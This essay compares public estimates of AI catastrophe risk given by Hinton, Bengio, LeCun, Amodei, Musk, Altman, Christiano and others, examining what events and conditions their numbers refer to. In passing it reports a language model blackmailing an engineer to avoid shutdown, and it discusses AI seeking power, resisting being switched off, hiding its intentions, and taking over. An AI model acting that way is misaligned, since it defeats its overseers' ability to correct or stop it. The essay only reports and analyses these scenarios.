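In March 2026, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the 10 to 20% as the chance of a different event, extinction after somebody develops superintelligence. This is a conditional probability, so a person who thought superintelligence only 50% likely would have to halve it to get overall odds of extinction, ignoring other sources of risk.

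The distinction between conditional and overall odds has become less important for Hinton. In November 2026, when he was 78, he said he expected to see superintelligence in his lifetime, according to Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt*. If he thinks superintelligence is 95% likely, a conditional estimate of 10 to 20% becomes 9.5 to 19% overall, a difference too small to notice in an interview.

"Catastrophe" remains the vaguest of the events he gives odds for. Heute also reported that he thought an "AI Chernobyl" was likely within a year, in which AI agents might paralyse the global financial system for a week. Many people would call that catastrophic, but he obviously excludes it from the "catastrophic harm" to which he gave 10 to 20% in September, since he now thinks it likely and expects the world to recover. The harm he meant in September must be far worse, perhaps close to extinction,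 which would explain why he gives it the same range as extinction.

The 2025 and 2026 interviews are further evidence that Hinton applies one rough sense of danger to every disaster he is asked about. Improvisation is therefore the best explanation for his answers, but he isn't inventing a new number each time, because that rough sense has been stable for over two years.

### A nearer date

His expectations about timing have changed much more, and they are the best example in his record of a view revised in response to evidence. In March 2023 he thought general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less. By April 2025, Nolan reported, he thought AGI could arrive in ten years or less. In the July session he worried that the futurist Ray Kurzweil might be right to expect superintelligence by 2029. The wording of the milestone varies, but the forecasts all move in the same direction, and he connects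 them with progress he had seen.

The nearer date has visibly affected his odds only on Newsnight, where he accepted 10% for a single decade, as NDTV Profit (2026) reported. The presenter had supplied both the figure and the deadline, so his answer is weaker evidence than if he had volunteered them. When she asked how AI could kill everyone, he mentioned biological viruses, computer viruses and cyber attacks, and "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to". The phrase "if it wanted to" indicates that he was thinking of an AI acting on its own aims, not a terrorist using one.

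凤凰网 reported that Hinton put the chance of extinction within ten years at "higher than 10%". That wording came from the question, and he replied that 10% seemed not unreasonable. The difference is small, but anyone charting his odds would record a rise from "about 10%" to "above 10%" that he never announced.

Responding to claims that the risk was zero, Hinton said his position had always been that the risk was considerable and that nobody could assess it scientifically. The range he gives has stayed the same since June 2024, but his record as a whole is less consistent, since in March 2023 he would go no further than "not inconceivable".

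He also doesn't always give a number now. In November 2026 he told Channel 4 News there was a "significant chance" of a superintelligent AI turning against humanity, according to 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*. That phrase could mean anything from 5% to 50%, so it is consistent with the 10 to 20% he usually gives but doesn't confirm that estimate.

### Jensen Huang's objection

In the autumn of 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, criticized Hinton's estimate of 10% or more on the podcast *The Ezra Klein Show*. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reported that he also called such warnings harmful and doubted that frightening people served any purpose. According to 凤凰网, Huang said he loved Hinton but hated his predictions, and claimed they had all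 been wrong.

The last criticism goes too far. Hinton was badly wrong about radiologists and has admitted it, but nobody can yet judge the accuracy of a forecast of extinction within decades. Events since 2023 have not discredited his expectation that year that powerful AI would come sooner than he had thought.

Hinton and Huang agree more than the headlines suggested about whether the number is scientific. Hinton had told CNN in August that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reported, and he replied to Huang that an estimate of zero is a guess too. Huang's own forecast, as quoted by NDTV Profit, was a 0% chance that AI destroys the world by 2030, and it didn't come from an experiment either.

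Zero is a bolder claim than 10%. A forecaster at 10% can move up or down as evidence comes in, but one at exactly zero is claiming that nothing she could learn would raise her estimate. The average of her possible later estimates must also be zero, and since none of them can be negative, all of them must be zero. Huang presumably meant that the risk was too small to matter. That is reasonable to argue, but it is also a judgement without a formal method behind it.

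Their forecasts also have different deadlines. A steady risk of 10% per decade comes to a little over 4% between September 2026 and the end of 2030. But if the danger begins only when somebody builds superintelligence, and that takes until the mid-2030s, Hinton's odds through 2030 could be close to Huang's. They would still disagree about the 2030s, which Huang's forecast doesn't cover.

Hinton also told NDTV that people who see no chance of harm have a large financial interest in not slowing AI down, and he named Huang, who wants to sell more chips. According to 凤凰网, he added that people's gut feelings tend to match their economic interests. This is a fair reason to give Huang's confidence less weight, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. Hinton himself doesn't obviously stand to gain from raising alarm. When Fortune wrote about him in 2023, he was an investor in Cohere, an AI company whose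 chief executive was complaining about fearmongering.

His main defence, in the Guardian interview of October 2026, is that Huang has misunderstood what the number is for. Hinton compared AI to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing and then said, "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," as quoted in English in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. It is unclear whether he gave new odds in that interview. 凤凰网 reported the 10 to 20% as a new statement, but 聯合新聞網's *川普把AI改名「超級智慧」* described it as an earlier estimate that Huang had attacked. If it was an earlier estimate, the Guardian entry in the table shows how Hinton explains his number, but not whether it has changed.

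The bus argument would work equally well with a much lower number, since most people would stay off a bus with a 2% chance of crashing. If the purpose is only to make people take the danger seriously, Hinton has no particular reason to prefer 10% to 5%, or 20% to 10%, and small differences between his figures aren't meaningful. According to retellings of his interviews with Die Zeit and Der Standard that autumn, he made a similar point, repeating the 10 to 20% estimate and calling a figure of 11.73% meaningless.

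Hinton described the number more hopefully to reporters in Vienna. News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton* reported that he objected to being called a "doomer". He said deniers put the chance at zero and prophets of doom put it at 99%, while reasonable people like him saw a significant chance. He said the number reflected a serious possibility of catastrophe, but also that we will probably be fine if we do the right thing.

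So the same 10 to 20% can correctly be read as a reason for nobody to get on the bus, or as a sign that the passengers will probably arrive. If Hinton adapts to his listeners, he seems to do it mostly in how he explains the range, since he gives much the same figures to British, American, Indian and Austrian audiences. The words "if we do the right thing" leave some doubt about the conditions. If the 80 to 90% chance of survival assumes that governments act sensibly, the risk without that assumption would be higher than 10 to 20%. It might be much higher, since he blames companies for neglecting safety and governments for regulating too slowly.

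### Bengio's 20%

In May 2023, on the day Hinton warned a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "smart things can outsmart us", Bengio told the Associated Press that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. The main difference, he said, was that Hinton was "kind of a pessimistic person" while he was more of an optimist. He worried that simply announcing "We're doomed" wouldn't help. His chief concern then was that people would use AI to destabilise democracies, for instance through disinformation and cyber attacks.

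Two months later, in July 2023, an ABC News article about "p(doom)" reported that Bengio, by his own account the more optimistic of the two, put the chance of a catastrophe at about 20%, while Hinton's figure that year was about 10%. Bengio may still have been right about their temperaments, and the two men may have had different catastrophes in mind.

Bengio also gave some of his reasoning, which Hinton has rarely done. He thought there was a 50% chance of AI reaching human-level ability within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that somebody, or the AI itself, would then turn it against humanity. Multiplying the two gives

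0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

and since the second factor is above 50%, the product is above 25%. His stated 20% is lower than his own components imply.

The likeliest explanation is a missing step. An attack on humanity can fail, because people may detect it in time or have defences of their own. To get from his two components to 20%, Bengio needs a third factor for the chance that the attack succeeds:

P(catastrophe) = P(human-level AI) × P(attack | human-level AI) × P(success | attack).

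To get Bengio's 20%, the chance that an attack succeeds has to be about 80% if an attack is only just more likely than not (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2), or 50% if an attack is 80% likely. Anyone who thinks people would usually defeat such an attack should have lower odds than Bengio's, even if they accept everything else he said.

The first component of his estimate covers only the decade to 2033, but human-level AI could arrive later and be just as dangerous. If he thought it was almost certain to arrive eventually, and equally risky whenever it came, his odds over the century would be close to 40%. So the 20% makes sense either as the risk from AI that arrives by about 2033, or as a longer-term figure that assumes people will be better prepared later.

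He may also have had a rough sense of 20% first and offered the components afterwards, in which case there is no reason to expect them to multiply exactly. A gap of a few percentage points is small for numbers given in conversation. Rough components are still more useful than a total alone, because critics can dispute a particular component and readers can more easily see which one changed in a later estimate.

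One of the components has probably changed. In a TED talk, Bengio said researchers had expected AI to take decades or centuries, "but it might be just in a few years". If the chance of human-level AI within ten years rose from 50% to 80% and nothing else changed, his 20% would become 32%. This calculation is only an illustration, and better safeguards could have lowered the other factors in the meantime.

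Bengio's more recent warnings don't include percentages. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that nobody should release models that people could turn against us or that might "evade human control", and that such models were on the horizon. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) includes him among the five, but its comparison of their odds gives a figure or a near-certainty for others and nothing for him. He has also described the current course as playing Russian roulette with humanity. People use that expression for any reckless gamble, though the literal odds with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, about 17%, are close to his old figure.

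Bengio has also warned of the danger without giving odds. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that made the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which people with very different odds could all sign. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose 2026 edition concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. That conclusion is consistent with his 20% estimate, which was about human-level AI, and with his testimony, which was about future models.

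### LeCun's comparisons

LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and later founded AMI Labs, thinks both of his fellow winners are far too worried. He spoke to Thompson in July 2025, the day before Hinton did, and Thompson summarised his case on stage. By Thompson's account, LeCun argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from text. They have no working model of the world and can't plan, so he thinks they can't become powerful enough to threaten anyone. He also thinks they are relatively unlikely to turn out hostile, because somebody would have to design bad intentions into them.

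Hinton disputed both points. He said that AI was improving at everything LeCun had listed, and that nobody needs to design bad intentions into it. An AI agent must be able to set smaller goals to reach a large one, just as someone travelling from Switzerland to North America must first get to an airport. Gaining power and avoiding being switched off both help with almost any goal. He cited a language model that had blackmailed an engineer who was going to shut it down, although nobody had trained it to do so.

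Hinton and LeCun therefore disagree partly because they were discussing different systems. LeCun's reassurance, in Thompson's summary, applied to language models "as currently constructed", while Hinton was talking about what those models would become. Someone could accept LeCun's description of the systems of 2025 and still share Hinton's fear of their successors. But LeCun also rejects the idea that hostile goals arise by themselves, and if he is right, more capable successors needn't be more dangerous.

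LeCun also thinks the odds are misleading because AI "could actually save humanity from extinction", a view newspapers contrasted with Hinton's 10 to 20% in December 2024. t3n's *KI-Pionier warnt* reported that he thought AI could help solve problems such as climate change and poverty. Suppose humanity faces a 1% risk of extinction this century without AI, and that AI would halve that risk but add a 0.1% risk of its own. The total risk would fall to 0.6%, but a person's p(doom) would include only the 0.1%. Hinton's odds are too high for such a reduction to offset, unless he also thought the other dangers were enormous.

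LeCun has given his odds as comparisons. According to compiled lists, he considers an AI catastrophe less likely than an asteroid strike. In an April 2026 post on X, quoted by Scribner, he wrote that any guess would be a wild one, but that p(doom) was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Each comparison sets only an upper limit on his odds, which depends on how likely the other disaster is.

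The last asteroid impact known to have caused a mass extinction happened about 66 million years ago. One such impact in 66 million years is a chance of roughly 1 in 660,000 per century. If LeCun meant an asteroid of that size, his odds of an AI catastrophe this century would have to be below 0.00015%. Smaller asteroids strike more often, so the limit would be much higher if he meant one that destroys a city.

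Nuclear war has no comparable record, so the upper limit implied by LeCun's remark depends on whose estimate of nuclear war you use. Someone who puts the chance of a nuclear holocaust this century at 10% could read "a lot less likely" as 2% or below, while someone who puts it at 1% might read it as 0.2%. LeCun didn't give his own odds of nuclear war or a time frame in the remark. A nuclear holocaust might also leave survivors, so the remark may not be about extinction.

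The two comparisons don't conflict, since anyone who thinks nuclear war is more likely than a giant asteroid can accept both. But the nuclear comparison's limit of 2% is about 13,000 times higher than the asteroid comparison's limit of 1 in 660,000. If LeCun's private estimate had risen from one in a million to one in 200, he would have had to abandon the asteroid comparison but could still have made the nuclear one. The change of comparison is no evidence that his estimate rose. He may have been answering people who had mentioned nuclear war, as the 2023 statement on extinction does.

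## The heads of AI companies: Amodei, Musk, Altman and others

People who run AI companies have a financial stake in how the public sees the technology. Giving a high p(doom) might help them win the regulation they want or advertise how powerful their products are, while giving a low one might reassure investors. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all said that AI could end badly while building it.

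The table lists their main statements, and those of a few colleagues, beside what each man was doing at the time. A dash marks a detail missing from the published accounts.

| Date and venue | Speaker | Event | Number | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011, LessWrong | Shane Legg | Extinction soon after human-level AI | 5–50% | Co-founder of DeepMind, then a year old |
| 2017, talk to Neuralink staff | Musk | "Success", probably in making AI safe | 5–10% | Co-founder of OpenAI, then a nonprofit |
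| July 2023, Fortune conference | Amodei | AI "will go wrong" | 10% or 20% | Had raised $450 million |
| October 2023, probably a podcast | Amodei | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | 10–25% | Had just secured money from Amazon |
| February 2024, podcast | Demis Hassabis | — | Above zero | Head of Google DeepMind |
| October 2024, Riyadh | Musk | AI "goes bad" | 10–20% | Reportedly raising money for xAI |
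| July 2025, podcast | Benjamin Mann | — | 0–10% | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| September 2025, Washington | Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | Suggesting a tax on AI companies |
| October 2025, video interview | Altman | — | Above zero | Head of OpenAI |
| July 2026, The Economist | Musk | Killer robots wipe out humanity | "not zero" | Had recently listed SpaceX, which now includes xAI |

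### Amodei's 25%

Amodei co-founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. In July 2023, an interviewer at a Fortune conference asked him whether he was an optimist or a pessimist. *A.I. could become too independent for us to control* (Oreskovic, 2023) reports that Amodei saw a risk, "maybe 10% or 20%, that this will go wrong". He gave no time frame, and "go wrong" could include outcomes in which nobody dies.

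His better-known range, 10 to 25%, is from that autumn. Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All* (2023) reported on 17 October that he had recently given those odds of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilization as a whole. The source is probably a 6 October podcast episode, The Logan Bartlett Show's *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), which has a chapter called "Probability of AI Catastrophe".

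A civilization-scale catastrophe could leave billions of people alive. In a later post on regulation, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already saw a danger that future AI might produce biological weapons that could threaten millions, or misbehave on its own in ways that could, in extreme cases, threaten humanity. His range presumably covered both dangers. If a third of such catastrophes would kill everyone, a 10–25% chance of catastrophe would mean roughly a 3–8% chance of extinction.

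Amodei sounded calmer in November 2024. Hays (2024), in *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*, reported that he didn't think AI models put humanity in any immediate danger. That statement covers a much shorter period than the range he gave in 2023, so it doesn't mean he had lowered that range.

On 17 September 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei for his p(doom) at a summit in Washington. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), Amodei replied "I really hate that term", then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". His wording differs from both of Axios' descriptions of the question. The article explains p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, while Axios' post about the exchange, reproduced in Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance*, says VandeHei asked for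 the probability that AI "ends in disaster".

He may have believed 25% all along, since it was already inside his 2023 range, and Axios noted that he had given that number before. It is more than two fifths higher than the middle of that range, 17.5%, but the accounts of the summit don't mention him naming any new evidence that raised his estimate.

The event he described was also broader, since things could go really, really badly without a catastrophe on the scale of civilization. If his beliefs hadn't changed, his odds should have been at least as high as before. He probably repeated the top of his range for a more loosely described event.

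Amodei can't have meant his description very exactly, because a 25% chance of things going really badly and a 75% chance of them going really, really well leave no room for a mediocre future. He had predicted that AI might push unemployment to 10 or 20% within five years, and at the same summit he called heavy job losses likely enough that Anthropic felt "a need to warn the world" (Axios, *Washington's next big debate*, 2025). Much of his 25% could be about jobs if he counts mass unemployment as going really badly; otherwise, his 75% has to include futures with mass unemployment.

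### Whether the audience moved Amodei's number

Amodei's upper figure was 20% when he spoke to Fortune's business audience. It was 25% in October 2023, soon after Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) described Anthropic as having received billions from Amazon and Google. If the range comes from Logan Bartlett's podcast, he gave it to a host who is a professional software investor. In Washington he gave a single figure, 25%.

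His number rose as his listeners changed from business people to policymakers, so his audience may have influenced it. But AI also improved throughout those two years, and he described the event differently each time, so he may have changed his mind or been estimating the odds of different events. Three statements are too few to choose between these explanations.

Amodei's motives were already in dispute seven weeks before the summit, when Fortune (2025) reported that he had "vehemently" denied accusations from Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The timing of the Washington figure is equally consistent with him trying to worry officials into regulating AI and with him wanting regulation because he is worried himself. He also suggested taxing AI companies, which would cost Anthropic money, and this is slight evidence against the idea that he gives whatever warning is good for business.

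In 2026 Amodei described the danger mostly in words rather than numbers. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, described a "rite of passage" for humanity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised the essay as warning of a "real danger" of civilization-level damage unless people intervene quickly and sensibly.

That condition could change the number a lot. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance of good intervention, and that it would cut the risk to 10%. For his overall odds to be 25%, the risk without intervention would have to be 40%, because 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. These inputs are invented, but they show how he could put the overall risk at 25% and still warn that it would be much higher if nobody acts.

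On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He acknowledged that people may lose control of AI and called on the industry to slow down. We can't tell from the essay whether his odds had changed, because "may" is compatible with almost any percentage and losing control is a different event from things going really badly.

Amodei's essay came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, in an offering that Axios reported could value the company at $2 trillion. Musk had recently called Anthropic the leader in AI, and the leading company has something to gain if all companies slow down together. But Amodei has said since 2023 that the odds of disaster could be as high as one in four, so he might have written the same essay without that advantage.

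Reporters still cite different estimates from him. On 9 September 2026, one Axios article gave 25% and another, by Scribner, gave 10–25%. Both articles quote him accurately, but from different years.

### What Musk meant by "success"

Musk seems to have changed his mind far more than Amodei. In 2017 he showed a documentary about AI to the staff of Neuralink, his company for connecting brains to computers, and told them, "Maybe there's a five to 10 percent chance of success." If anything short of success meant catastrophe, he was putting the odds of catastrophe at 90 to 95%. In 2024 he put them at 10 to 20%.

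The quotation is reliable, since a magazine journalist was in the room, but what Musk meant by it is less clear. The Independent added "of making AI safe" in square brackets and told readers that Musk thought there was a very small chance humans would be safe. The Next Web's *Elon Musk basically confirms AI is coming to eradicate the human race* (2017) went further and reported his prediction as "AI is probably going to kill us all", which he hadn't said in the quoted sentence.

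Taken that way, the reversal would be very large. A 90% chance of catastrophe means odds of 9 to 1 in favour, and a 20% chance means odds of 4 to 1 against. To move from one to the other, a rational person would need evidence 36 times more likely to appear if AI goes well than if it ends in catastrophe. To move from 95% to 10%, the evidence would have to be 171 times more likely. It is hard to think of anything between 2017 and 2024 that could have been so reassuring, especially to someone who expected AI to overtake people within a few years.

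He may have been talking about the chances of his own project. Neuralink shared its building with OpenAI, which he had co-founded as a nonprofit to reduce the dangers of AI. OpenAI was up against Google's DeepMind, which had far more money, and Musk told the journalist, "I expect to lose." But humanity could survive the failure of his project, because somebody else might make AI safe or it might turn out less dangerous than he feared. Assuming that success would rule out a catastrophe,

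P(catastrophe) = P(failure) × P(catastrophe | failure).

If the chance of failure is 90 to 95%, an overall risk of 10 to 20% means that failure leads to catastrophe about 11 to 22% of the time. On this reading, he could have held the same view in 2017 and 2024.

Musk may instead have used "success" to mean that people would stay in control. That would have been a natural topic for Neuralink's staff, since the company's purpose was to help human brains keep up with machines. In July 2026 he still thought people were unlikely to be in charge in ten years, and compared them to chimpanzees living alongside a far more intelligent species. If he meant that in 2017, his forecast has hardly changed, but he no longer thinks of losing control as a disaster.

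Musk's public statements that year are also consistent with odds below 90%. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) reports that in July 2017 he called AI the "greatest risk we face as a civilization". A 10% risk would fit that description if he thought every other threat was smaller.

The setting slightly favours the reading that he was talking about his own project. But his remark is too ambiguous to count as the largest reversal in the record or to be converted into a p(doom) of 90 to 95%.

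### From "goes bad" to "destroys the world"

Musk gave his clearest figure in October 2024, at an investment conference in Riyadh. He said AI was "most likely going to be great", but that the chance "that it goes bad" could be 10% to 20%. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance* that xAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $40 billion. The company had raised $6 billion earlier that year.

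This counts against the idea that he lowers his odds for investors. He was at an investment conference, and his company reportedly needed money, yet he volunteered a risk that would be alarming in any other industry. He may have softened the number, or he may have expected investors to hear mainly that the technology would be immensely powerful. Without a private estimate from the same month for comparison, we can't learn much from the timing.

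Later reports of Musk's estimate were more frightening. By June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) was reporting that he put the risk of AI destroying the world "as high as 20%". In September 2026, Scribner gave his p(doom) as around 20%. If these articles draw on the Riyadh remark, journalists dropped the lower end of his range and turned "goes bad" into the end of the world. Musk may instead have given 20% separately, perhaps because he had become more worried or because he chose the top of his range, as Amodei probably did.

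In July 2025, after his company released its Grok 4 model, Musk said that AI would most likely be good. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. This is a change in how he feels about the risk, which doesn't require a change in his odds.

### The Economist's question

In July 2026 The Economist's editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, interviewed Musk and brought up the figure of a 10 to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Musk didn't give that number himself, but many readers came away believing he had said it was still his estimate.

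According to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), the interviewer reminded Musk that he had once given a 10 to 20% chance of "killer robots wiping out humanity" and asked whether he had changed his view. He answered that the risk was still "not zero", but that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked again whether he still put the chance at 10 to 20%, he talked about the heat death of the universe, the very distant future in which everything has cooled.

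In the summary above the transcript, Musk nonetheless maintains his estimate of 10 to 20%. Fong also attributed the figure to him in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*. Minton Beddoes' question may have started the confusion, since "killer robots wiping out humanity" is much more specific than "goes bad", the phrase used in Riyadh. She later spoke of 10 to 20% in ten years, a deadline he hadn't given in Riyadh.

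It would be just as wrong to record a fall to barely above zero. In Riyadh he had said the chances "aren't zero" immediately after giving 10 to 20%, so he can use that phrase for odds that high. His estimate at the time of the interview is unknown.

His dates did change, moving later while Geoffrey Hinton's moved earlier. In Riyadh he expected AI to be able to do anything a person can within a year or two, and to match all humans combined about three years after that, in late 2028 or 2029. In July 2026 he expected it to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, around 2031. A forecaster who thought the danger began at that point should have given lower odds of a catastrophe by 2030, but not necessarily of one this century.

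The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* called Musk's decision to be optimistic "a choice that conveniently serves his own interests". The interview was his first long one since SpaceX went public, and the company's shares had fallen to a fifth below the price at which they first traded, so a cheerful view of AI would plainly have suited him.

But he had said much the same in July 2025, well before the listing, so the fall in the shares can't explain why he first became more cheerful. Owning an AI company might explain it, as he owned one both times. He also said he couldn't see any way to stop the technology. He had helped to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and thought it had only made everyone go faster. He said one could "be sad about it or join the club". Being unable to stop the technology is a reason to stop worrying, or at least to stop talking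 about the risk, but it isn't evidence that the risk is lower.

Minton Beddoes also asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of blowing up. The transcript has him replying, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," though its speaker labels are unreliable around that point. Hinton uses a similar comparison to argue that nobody would accept such odds, whereas Musk seems to think everyone is already exposed to the risk.

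He told The Economist that AI can take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. If his odds change with his mood, he could give different numbers in interviews a few days apart without having seen any new evidence.

### Altman's words

Altman has more often described the danger than put odds on it. In 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he joked that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but there would be great companies in the meantime. In January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us".

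Only the joke implies a probability. Taken seriously, "most likely" would mean above 50%, but he presumably wasn't serious. "Lights out" describes how bad the worst outcome would be, not how likely it is. LeCun could agree that extinction is the worst case and still think it less likely than an asteroid strike.

In an interview published in October 2025, Altman said his p(doom) was above zero and "big enough to take seriously". That phrase could describe an estimate of 0.01% as well as one of 30%. Even a 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, which most governments would take seriously.

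In September 2026 he was more sombre. He told Axios that AI models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", as Scribner reported. He expressed uncertainty but again gave no number. He may well have become more worried between the two interviews, but without numbers nobody can measure the change or show that he contradicted himself.

OpenAI's rising value doesn't fully explain the changes in Altman's wording. It could explain the step from "lights out" in 2023 to the milder "big enough to take seriously" in 2025, since investors had valued the company at $157 billion by October 2024. But his remark about unknown waters doesn't fit, because OpenAI was worth far more by then. Musk put it at $800 billion in July 2026, while complaining that Altman had turned a nonprofit into a business.

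Altman may also withhold a number because he thinks any number would be made up. Hinton believes much the same but gives one anyway, so they may differ in habit rather than opinion.

### DeepMind, Google and a second Anthropic founder

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has been as careful as Altman. In February 2024 he said only that his p(doom) was above zero and that the question was worth researching very carefully. He told the World Economic Forum that the arrival of AGI would put us in "uncharted territory", according to its transcript. Fortune reported in August 2026 that his colleague Lila Ibrahim also thought the odds weren't zero and was wary of giving a percentage.

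This could be an official company position, or just caution shared by colleagues. Hassabis has also proposed that the US government set up a body through which the industry would test its own models for dangers. A higher estimate of the risk might have made that proposal seem more urgent, but he doesn't appear to have offered one.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, was less guarded in May 2011, when the company was a year old and Google hadn't yet bought it. Answering a questionnaire on LessWrong, he said the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

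Legg's answer has a clear event and a clear condition, unlike most later answers. His range is wide, from 5% to 50%. Hassabis's "above zero" is compatible with all of it, so the two founders may agree completely or differ by a factor of ten or more. Legg's figure is also too old to show what he thinks now, although people sometimes quote it as if it were recent.

Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but he was optimistic because he thought a higher risk would make people more likely to rally and prevent a catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 40% if nobody reacts, and there is a 75% chance that people rally successfully. The final risk is then 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. If the underlying risk were 60% but the chance of a successful rally rose to 85%, the final risk would fall slightly, to 0.6 × 0.15 = 9%.

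So Pichai could honestly call the risk high in one interview and low in the next. His argument depends on people noticing the danger in time, and it would fail for an AI system that hid its intentions until it was too late to stop it.

Benjamin Mann, one of Amodei's co-founders at Anthropic, put his p(doom) at 0 to 10% in July 2025. Two months later, in Washington, Amodei put his at 25%, at least two and a half times Mann's figure. Both had access to the same research and stood to gain from the company's success. They may have meant different events, since Amodei described his so loosely. Still, the gap suggests that Anthropic's founders had not agreed on a frightening number for marketing purposes.

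Mann's range is also hard to reconcile with his colleague Evan Hubinger's September 2026 estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Hubinger counted only extinction, and only over ten years, which should lower his estimate, yet it is above the top of Mann's range. Mann gave his range fourteen months earlier, so he may have raised his odds since then as AI progressed. If he hasn't, he and Hubinger disagree about the risk.

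## Researchers and commentators who explained their numbers

Interviews rarely have room for more than a percentage and a sentence of explanation. Some researchers and commentators have explained exactly which events their numbers refer to or what changed their minds. Their explanations make it easier to tell whether someone gave a different number because their beliefs changed or because they were answering a different question.

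### Paul Christiano's several probabilities

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train ChatGPT, in which a model learns to give answers that people rate highly. He later founded the Alignment Research Center. In April 2023, he published the post "My views on 'doom'", largely because people had misinterpreted numbers he had quoted on a podcast.

The post gives a set of probabilities instead of a single p(doom). It defines "powerful AI" as AI good enough to make human labour obsolete, and "most humans" as more than half.

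| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but build smarter ones that eventually do | 7% |
| AI takeover by either route | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die in that period for other reasons | 9% |
| Most humans die in that period for any reason | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

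The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death without a takeover and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as people collectively going crazy during a period of rapid change. Christiano could therefore have truthfully answered "What's your p(doom)?" with 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%. One reader, who put his own odds of an irreversibly bad future at 80 to 90%, replied that he had thought Christiano's were closer to 20% than 50%.

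Journalists put different estimates from Christiano in their headlines. Futurism's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* quotes his estimate on the *Bankless* podcast of a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. He also gave roughly even odds of "doom shortly after you have AI systems that are human level". Futurism's headline used the top of the 10 to 20% range, while The Independent's headline on 3 May 2023 announced a 50% chance of "doom".

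Seven weeks before that headline, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, had listed Christiano at 10 to 20%. That range and The Independent's figure both fit the set of estimates Christiano published in between, but anyone who compared only the two articles would have thought his fears had more than doubled in under two months.

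Christiano also warned that he gives different numbers on different days. Sometimes this is because he has considered new evidence, but normally it is because the numbers express the same belief imprecisely. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He advised readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure.

Christiano is unusually frank about improvising his numbers, and how much they vary is a rough yardstick for everyone else's. In odds, 33% is about 1 to 2 and 66% is about 2 to 1, so his answer can vary fourfold without any change in his views. Geoffrey Hinton's rise from 10% (1 to 9) to 20% (1 to 4), the top of his later range, is a little over twofold. Unless Hinton's estimates are more precise than Christiano's, a change of that size could be ordinary day-to-day variation.

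### What Christiano assumed people would do

The percentages in the post already allow for people trying to prevent a catastrophe. In the comments, Christiano put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% overall. Another commenter gave a conditional estimate of 95% or more. Christiano thought this pointed to a real disagreement, because nobody had persuaded him that takeover would happen by default.

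Part of the gap came from the conditions, though. The commenter assumed that whatever people tried would be insufficient, which excludes every case in which the problem is easy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, and that takeover always follows if it is hard and nobody solves it. One person could then consistently put the risk at 50% if nobody tries and at 100% if the problem needs solving and people fail to solve it.

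### Christiano's nearer dates

On 9 September 2026, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk, all things considered, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A steady 4% a year would come to 11.5% over three years. A 15% risk over three years requires an average of about 6% a year in the second and third years, so he expected the risk to grow.

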